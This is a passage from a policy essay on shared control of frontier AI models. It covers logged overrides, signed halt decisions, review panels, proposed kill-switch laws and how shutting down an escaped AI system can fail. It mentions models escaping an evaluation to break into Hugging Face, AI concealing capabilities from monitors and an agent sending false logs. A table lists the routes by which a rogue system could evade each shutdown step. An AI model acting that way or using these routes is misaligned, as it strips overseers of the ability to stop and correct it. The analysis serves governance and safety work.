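The enclave can make logging a condition of using the override. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes this approach for decryption. Several "trustees", which are simple automatic programs, each hold a share of the decryption key. Each trustee stores the last log root it received and uses its share only if it receives two proofs, one that the log contains the request and one that the log has only grown since that root. With a threshold rule, nobody can decrypt until enough trustees have verified these proofs.

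Cheval and colleagues used a software tool, ProVerif, to prove that if someone's secret gets out, and that person can read and verify the log, they will find the decryption request there. If they can't access the log, they should assume that somebody has decrypted their data. The proof assumes that the trustees follow their instructions. It does not show whether a request was proper, because a trustee checks only that somebody recorded it.

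For an emergency patch to a jointly controlled model, the procedure could be:

1. The keyholders who approve the patch sign a request that names the exact file and gives a reason.
2. The log operator adds the request and produces the two proofs.
3. At least four of the five witnesses sign the new root.
4. The enclave checks the proofs and signatures, and makes sure that nobody has used the same receipt before.
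5. It installs the patch and logs the outcome as a second entry.

If a request has no second entry, either the patch failed or somebody interfered with the record, and the reviewers should find out which.

If an override must be logged before it takes effect, an unreachable log would block an emergency stop. An attacker could cut the connection first and leave the keyholders unable to halt the model. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, avoids such delays by checking later. Ben Laurie, one of its designers, explains that a browser accepts a certificate on the log's signed promise to include it, and anyone can later demand proof that the log did so. But an attacker can act unseen until that check is made.

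One answer is to let stops go ahead without a log receipt for a short time, but to always require a receipt for wider powers, such as releasing the weights. If a release went unlogged, reviewers would have nothing to examine.

| Action | If the log is out of reach |
|---|---|
| Stop the model or disable a tool | Goes ahead for up to six hours, and the enclave publishes a numbered record once the connection returns |
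| Install a patch | Waits |
| Release the weights or replace a keyholder | Waits |

After six hours, a second keyholder would have to sign to keep the model off. Someone could still destroy the machine before it published its record. The cloud company is best placed to do that, but it would gain little, since it can already stop the model by cutting the power.

Making patches wait for the witness servers adds a small risk of deadlock. If each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, a rule requiring four of the five fails about 0.1% of the time. By comparison, the chance that too few people can be reached to approve a patch is 5.1%. But an attacker who wants to block a repair can now also do so by disabling two of the servers.

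### Logging secret decisions

Publishing the reason for an override can be dangerous. If attackers read in the log that a certain kind of question gets past the model's filter, they can use the flaw before everyone has the patch.

Courts have a similar problem with secret surveillance orders, because a suspect who learns of an order can destroy evidence, but permanent secrecy hides abuse. In 2018 the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and others designed a system for US federal courts in which judges, police and technology companies publish commitments to their actions. A commitment is like a sealed envelope that the sender can't alter but can open later. The parties use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to show that their actions match the commitments. For example, a company could prove that it handed over only data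 covered by a judge's order. Courts could also jointly compute totals, such as the number of orders in a year, without revealing individual cases.

AI keyholders could use the simplest part of this straight away. The log would hold a single hash of the reason combined with a long random number, and the keyholders would publish the reason and the number after the repair. Without the random number, outsiders could hash likely reasons until one matched. (Valsorda's log had the same weakness with email addresses, so he switched to a kind of hash that only the service can compute.) The reviewers would need to see the full reason immediately, and someone would have to set a publication date, or the reason might never be made public.

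### What does a signed decision prove?

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, designs a record for emergency decisions about whether to restart an AI agent that has halted itself. Monitoring software estimates how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from an approved baseline. If the drift stays above a limit, the agent stops and may not clear the halt itself. A named person must choose whether to resume the agent, refuse to resume it, or change the baseline.

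The record, which he calls an Accountability Proof Block, has three parts:

- **Evidence**, which the system writes: hashes of the baseline and of the agent's activity so far, the drift estimate, the time, the cause and a unique event number.
- **Decision**, which the person writes: their identity, their choice, the reason for it and its scope.
- **Signature**, which the person makes over the evidence and the decision together.

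The person making the decision uses a private key to sign the evidence and the decision as a single message, so nobody can later attach the decision to different evidence. The software can't produce this signature because it doesn't have the person's key.

Fernandez concludes that the signer can't deny the decision. That is a little too strong, because he leaves stolen keys out of scope, and a signer could still claim the key was stolen. The evidence is also only as reliable as the system that wrote it. A compromised monitor could report low drift, and an honest person would then sign false evidence.

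In the k-of-n version, k different people must sign the same evidence and decision. Fernandez tested this with three signers and 7,000 simulated events. The software rejected all 4,000 records that had too few signatures, a forged signature or the same signer counted twice. In another test, it caught all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse a record. Each record needs a unique number so that the software can detect duplicates. In a third test, Fernandez turned off the duplicate check and submitted one valid record 1,000 times within its five-minute lifetime, and the software accepted it every time. Without that check, someone could use a single override permission repeatedly until it expired.

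He also proves that every halt ends in either automatic recovery or a signed decision. In ten simulated runs, 2,012 of 3,812 halts ended in automatic recovery and 1,800 in a signed decision. But the proof assumes that someone is available to sign and excludes cases where signing devices can't be reached, so it doesn't solve deadlock.

A software rule made all the decisions in those runs, with no people involved. Under its default settings, all 1,800 decisions were to resume. With stricter settings and the same halts, it resumed 1,037 times, refused 727 times and changed the baseline 36 times. Both sets of records were valid. The signatures can't show which settings were wiser, so reviewers still have to judge the decisions.

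Fernandez says that the record doesn't control access. Someone with a valid key can sign a malicious decision, and the record will still pass every check. The record shows whose key approved the decision and that the system didn't invent it. He points to k-of-n signing, separation of duties and outside review as protection against malicious signers.

The log in Fernandez's prototype is weaker than a witnessed Merkle tree. It chains entries with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can rewrite the whole history. His 500 tampering tests assumed the attacker didn't have the key. They included deleting an entry from the middle of the log, which breaks the chain, but not deleting the newest entries, which leaves a shorter chain that still looks intact. Someone who wanted to hide an override would probably try deleting the newest entries first. Witnesses would notice, because a shorter log can't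 be an extension of a longer one. Fernandez suggests a Merkle tree and a public log for systems shared between organisations.

### The EU's 24-hour rule

EU law already has a procedure for using an AI system first and asking permission afterwards. The AI Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as software that compares faces in a street with a list of suspects. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. Even in these cases, a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

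In an urgent case the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 35* page, adds that they must keep urgent use to the absolute minimum and explain why they couldn't ask earlier. They must also notify two authorities of each use, according to FPF.

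Much of this procedure would suit an AI override, because the reviewer is independent, the user has to explain the urgency as well as the action, and a refusal has automatic consequences. But although the user must request approval within 24 hours, the Act sets no deadline for the answer, so the system could keep running if the judge is slow. Deleting the data also can't undo an arrest or erase what an officer remembers.

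*Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, puts the maximum fine for breaking the bans at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, though each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. It is still unknown whether the bans and fines restrain the police. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted that enforcement would begin only on 2 August 2026, and member states told the Commission that they had little practical experience with the bans.

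### A review for the five keyholders

The keyholders can't easily review one another. If three of them and the evaluator approved a patch, only two keyholders weren't involved, and those two may have opposed it from the start. A panel of three outsiders might work better, such as a retired judge, a security engineer and someone who represents the model's users. The keyholders would appoint them in advance for fixed terms and pay them from a common fund, so that no party could punish a ruling by withholding a fee. Any two could decide, so one absence wouldn't hold up a ruling.

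| Time after the override | What has to happen | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The log records the request and alerts all keyholders | The enclave refuses, except for a short stop |
| 24 hours | The user submits the evidence and explains why a normal vote couldn't wait | The panel treats the override as unjustified |
| 72 hours | The panel ratifies the override for now or rejects it | The override ends and the enclave reverses its effects where it can |
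| 30 days | The panel publishes its findings and any penalty | The user can't use the override again until it does |

If nobody ratifies an override, it should usually end, because if it continued by default, its user would benefit from delaying the review. Ending a stop means the keyholders may restart the model. Ending a patch means either returning to the old version or stopping the model, with the drawbacks described earlier. This default also gives the panel some power over the model, since two corrupt members could remove a good patch by doing nothing. Four keyholders could prevent that by adopting the patch in a normal vote.

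The panel should ask whether the user had good reason to believe there was an emergency, given what they knew at the time, and whether a narrower action would have been enough. He and Yu recommend keeping every individual vote and objection, including those on rejected requests, not just the final result. A reviewer could then see that the auditor had warned against a patch, or that the developer had tried five times before getting one approved.

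Penalties should depend on the kind of mistake. An honest false alarm should carry no penalty, so that people don't hesitate in a real emergency. A careless keyholder might lose its emergency powers for 90 days. A keyholder that deliberately abuses the override could lose its seat and the deposit it paid when it joined. The enclave could suspend an emergency power if two panel members sign, but the panel shouldn't be able to remove a keyholder's ordinary vote, because two people could then change who controls the model.

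### Does review change what people do?

The best evidence comes from hospital records. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied a large US academic medical centre whose monitoring system had caught 444 employees opening patients' records without authority in the first seven months of 2018. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night they were caught, telling them that it had identified the access and that the access violated privacy. The other 225 received no email.

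Four of the people who got the email (2%) did it again during the study, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The warning worked even though the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

The system also recorded the employees in the comparison group, and 40% of them offended again, 326 times in all. A log that nobody mentions seems to deter very little. More than a quarter of those repeat offences came within ten days of the first, so a review that takes a month to contact anyone would come too late to prevent many of them. Valsorda similarly says of software that logs are "useless without monitoring".

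The trial covered only one hospital, and one of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for detecting this kind of access. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but also says that the hospital chose the recipients at random. Of the 326 repeat offences, 313 involved the same patient as before, so the email may mainly have stopped people from looking again at the records of somebody they knew.

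Fear of punishment may also matter. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed 303 staff at a Taiwanese medical centre and found that those who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more likely to say they intended to follow the rules. Intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, and the correlation may arise because people who respect rules expect others to enforce them.

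These findings probably apply best to small, repeated misuse by people who expect to keep their jobs, such as an engineer who uses an emergency permission to skip a tedious vote. Such misuse is worth preventing, since hospital staff began using exceptions routinely when nobody could check the logs. But keyholders don't employ one another, so they can't dismiss each other as a hospital can dismiss a nurse. There is no comparable trial with organisations or governments, or with anything as valuable as a frontier model.

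### When punishment comes too late

A penalty deters someone who weighs costs and benefits only if

chance of being punished × penalty > gain from the abuse

If the panel punishes 80% of abuses, the penalty must exceed $12.5 million to deter a keyholder who could gain $10 million from one. If the panel punishes only 20%, the penalty must exceed $50 million. Better logs raise the share of abuses it punishes, but the penalty can't exceed what the offender has to lose. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can't pay a $50 million fine, and an employee who has been promised a new life abroad may not care about dismissal.

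Stolen weights may be worth far more than any deposit, and proving who released them doesn't bring them back. The police can delete a list of matched faces when a judge refuses permission, but a panel can't order a thief to delete a model and check that it was done.

The panel may also be unable to punish an offender. A state that holds one of the five keys can ignore a fine. If Davidson and colleagues are right that very capable AI could help a few people seize a country, those people would control the courts that might have tried them. Later review therefore deters misuse less as the model becomes more powerful.

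Other people believe they are right, so the prospect of later review doesn't deter them. An engineer who thinks a model is about to cause a disaster may accept losing their career to stop it. This is desirable if the engineer can only stop the model, but disastrous if the same conviction leads them to release the weights.

For irreversible acts, then, the other keyholders need to see the log entry before the act takes place. If the enclave releases the weights one second after recording the request, they will learn of it only after the weights are gone. A timelock gives them time to read the entry and cancel the release.

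## Can a government order override the keyholders?

A timelock doesn't help if a government orders the keyholders not to cancel. The five keyholders' policy controls every request that reaches the enclave, but a government can pressure the keyholders and the company that owns the machines. It can therefore override the system from outside, and no choice of threshold prevents this. How much a government can achieve depends on how many keyholders it can reach and whether it wants to stop the model or change it.

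### The export order of June 2026

The US government has already taken frontier models offline without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the reason was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

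Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls the result a de facto global shutdown. It summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

A ban on foreign nationals could also cause deadlock. Suppose one of the five keyholders is another country's regulator, and an order like this bars its staff from testing a new version of the model. The regulator would then have a good reason not to sign for that version, so the order could block the update without mentioning the keys.

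### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the federal government an explicit power to stop a model.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access to it and shut it down.

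The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
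- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The first item doesn't specify whose interference counts. A foreign keyholder who helped restart a model after a lawful stop might therefore create a new incident, which could justify another order.

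None of this counts if it happens during structured testing, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and those models had escaped theirs, so the Secretary could probably have issued an order. But OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied while the attack continued.

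An order has to be proportionate to the incident, and could require something milder than a shutdown. It has no time limit. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The Secretary must report each order to Congress.

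The official who gave the order therefore hears the first appeal and can win it by doing nothing. The review suggested for the five keyholders has the opposite default, because an override ends if nobody ratifies it. (The EU's 24-hour rule for police use of face recognition at least sends the first decision to someone independent.)

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company whose annual revenue had just reached the $500 million threshold could owe a full year's revenue in 25 days.

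In mid-November the bill was still a proposal. Feldgoise and colleagues list it alongside a Senate bill, S. 5417, and another House bill from Representative Kean. They note that some current proposals would let officials order a shutdown.

### California's order and recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on 18 September that gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to state law. These were to include a kill switch for frontier models, which an independent organisation would test on an ongoing basis. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) describes no power to shut a model down. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived an idea from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

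The recommendations released on 18 November went further. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

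The governor's summary does not specify which official would give the order, what would count as an emergency, how long a shutdown could last or who would review it. These questions now pass to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If California and Congress both acted, a California data centre could receive orders from two governments that define an emergency differently.

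### Deciding to stop a model, and managing to do it

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches while it is still dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The federal bill does name an official, the Secretary, and list the findings the Secretary must make. But the fourth finding is almost as easy to interpret broadly as the "serious harm" test discussed earlier, so a great deal would depend on the Secretary's restraint.

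A switch's location determines what it shuts off. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish several levels, from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Each level has an "intervention owner", who is technically able to carry out an order and may not be the model's developer or owner. For example, the intervention owner for a network could block a single address or cut the links between many, while the one for a data centre could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

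A government can go around the keyholders. For example, it could order a network company that holds no key to cut the model off from its users, which wouldn't require the keyholders' signatures. But a network company can only restrict access to the model; it can't repair the model or decrypt its weights.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut the electricity both quickly and lawfully. The paper places this step last in a series of six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control.

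| Response | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | It has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
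| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Network companies and internet exchanges | One missed route is enough to keep it connected, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Disconnect the building from the grid | Electricity company or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

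Colgan and colleagues identify several ways a power cut could fail. The right building may be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Backup power could keep the site running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. There are also legal and institutional uncertainties, so if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts.

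In the five-keyholder example, an order to the cloud company, which can switch off its own machines, would work much faster than an order to the electricity supplier, because backup power can keep a data centre running for days. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a fire that disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025. According to the state's environmental agency, the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in far less time than that.

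Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might reach the last step. The developer might be unwilling or unable to stop the system. The system might have compromised the tools used to control it. Or people might fail to agree quickly enough that it was out of control. The last of these is a deadlock, and joint control makes it more likely unless a single keyholder can order a stop. A capable AI system could cause all four problems on purpose by deceiving or threatening the people in charge.

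Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. That is slightly unfair to the federal bill, which requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability and the government to check that they comply. But the bill probably wouldn't cover their example, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations while sending the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the agent, and the firm that runs it may well earn less than $500 million from it, in which case the Secretary couldn't order the firm to stop it.

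### What an order can force under joint control

An order binds only keyholders who have staff, offices or money within the government's reach. A regulator in another country can ignore it, and that country's law may forbid compliance. National kill switches have the same limit. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the UK government rejected calls for one in September. The title quotes a remark about systems created in the US, which a British order might not reach.

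The table applies this to the five keyholders' policy described earlier. It assumes that the model also runs on a 90-day lease that needs four signatures to renew, and that keyholders within the government's reach obey the order while the others refuse.

| Keyholders within reach | What a government can force |
|---|---|
| 1 | A 72-hour stop, once in 30 days |
| 2 | Up to six days of stops in 30, a block on normal changes, and a lasting shutdown once the lease runs out |
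| 3 | Up to nine days of stops in 30, and an immediate patch if the evaluator is also within reach |
| 4 | Any normal change, such as a new version of the model |
| 5 | A new policy after 30 days, including one that hands over readable weights |

If the cloud company is one of the keyholders the government can reach, the government can do more than the table shows, because that company can keep its machines off without anyone else's signature. No single keyholder can similarly force a change to the model, unless the developer kept an unencrypted copy of the weights from training. A government could order the developer to hand over that copy.

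It is also easier to check that someone has obeyed an order to stop. Inspectors can see that machines are idle, but they can't easily tell whether a patched model behaves as the government wanted.

Keyholders should probably welcome a government's ability to halt a dangerous model in an emergency without gaining the power to rewrite it. This is less reassuring if the group adopted joint control partly to restrain that government, as with the kill switches in Forethought's international project. The United States could still shut down the project's computing capacity on its own soil.

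One government may also order the developer to stop the model while another orders its own regulator to keep it running. Under the policy, the stop order takes precedence for 72 hours, after which the model can run again. But if the data centre is in the country that ordered the stop, the cloud company can keep the machines off, and the other government's keyholder cannot prevent this. The location of the machines may therefore matter more than the number of keys each country holds.

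### Does the developer need a switch of its own?

A legal duty to keep a shutdown capability could conflict with joint control. Under the five keyholders' policy, the developer can stop the model alone, but only for 72 hours. An order under the federal bill has no end date. If the developer used its full 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the Secretary's answer could come on the seventh day, four days after the stop expired. To be sure of obeying, the developer would need a way to keep the model off indefinitely, even if the other four keyholders objected. The policy limits the length of stops to prevent this.

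Under the bill, the government must also consider requiring milder measures, such as disabling one capability or moving work to an earlier version of the model. If a developer had to be able to take these measures alone, it would hold part of the power to change the model. The pre-approved list of emergency actions suggested earlier would limit that power, because it wouldn't let the developer install anything new.

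A third conflict arises if keyholders have agreed to destroy their shares of a decryption key in an emergency. A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights, but destroying the shares would leave only an unreadable file, which a court might not accept as preservation.

A statute could instead require a jointly held switch. The bill obliges a company to "maintain a technical capability" to shut its model down, but doesn't require the company to be able to use it alone. The government could write rules that accept a switch needing, say, any two of five keyholders. The table assumes, as before, that each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable and a 5% chance of giving in to a coercer.

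| Who can operate the switch | Chance that too few are in reach | Chance that a coercer can force a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| Any two of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

A switch that needs two or three of the five keyholders is better than the developer's own switch on both counts, so a government that wants a dependable shutdown has its own reason to prefer one.

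These figures don't account for keyholders who refuse. If the developer is the only keyholder within the government's reach and the other four won't help, the government can't use a switch that needs two keys, and the developer faces fines for failing to do something it couldn't do. The bill would require the Secretary to consider the company's culpability and good-faith efforts when setting a fine, but few companies would want to rely on that. The rules could require at least two keyholders to be within the government's reach. Foreign keyholders might accept this if the switch could only stop the model and they had a say in restarting it.

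The enclave could also supply the time limit that the bill lacks. The government could hold a key that stops the model for seven days, with the stop continuing after that only if a court adds its signature. A government that disliked the court's decision could still order the cloud company to leave the machines off, but the other keyholders could see from the log that no court had signed.
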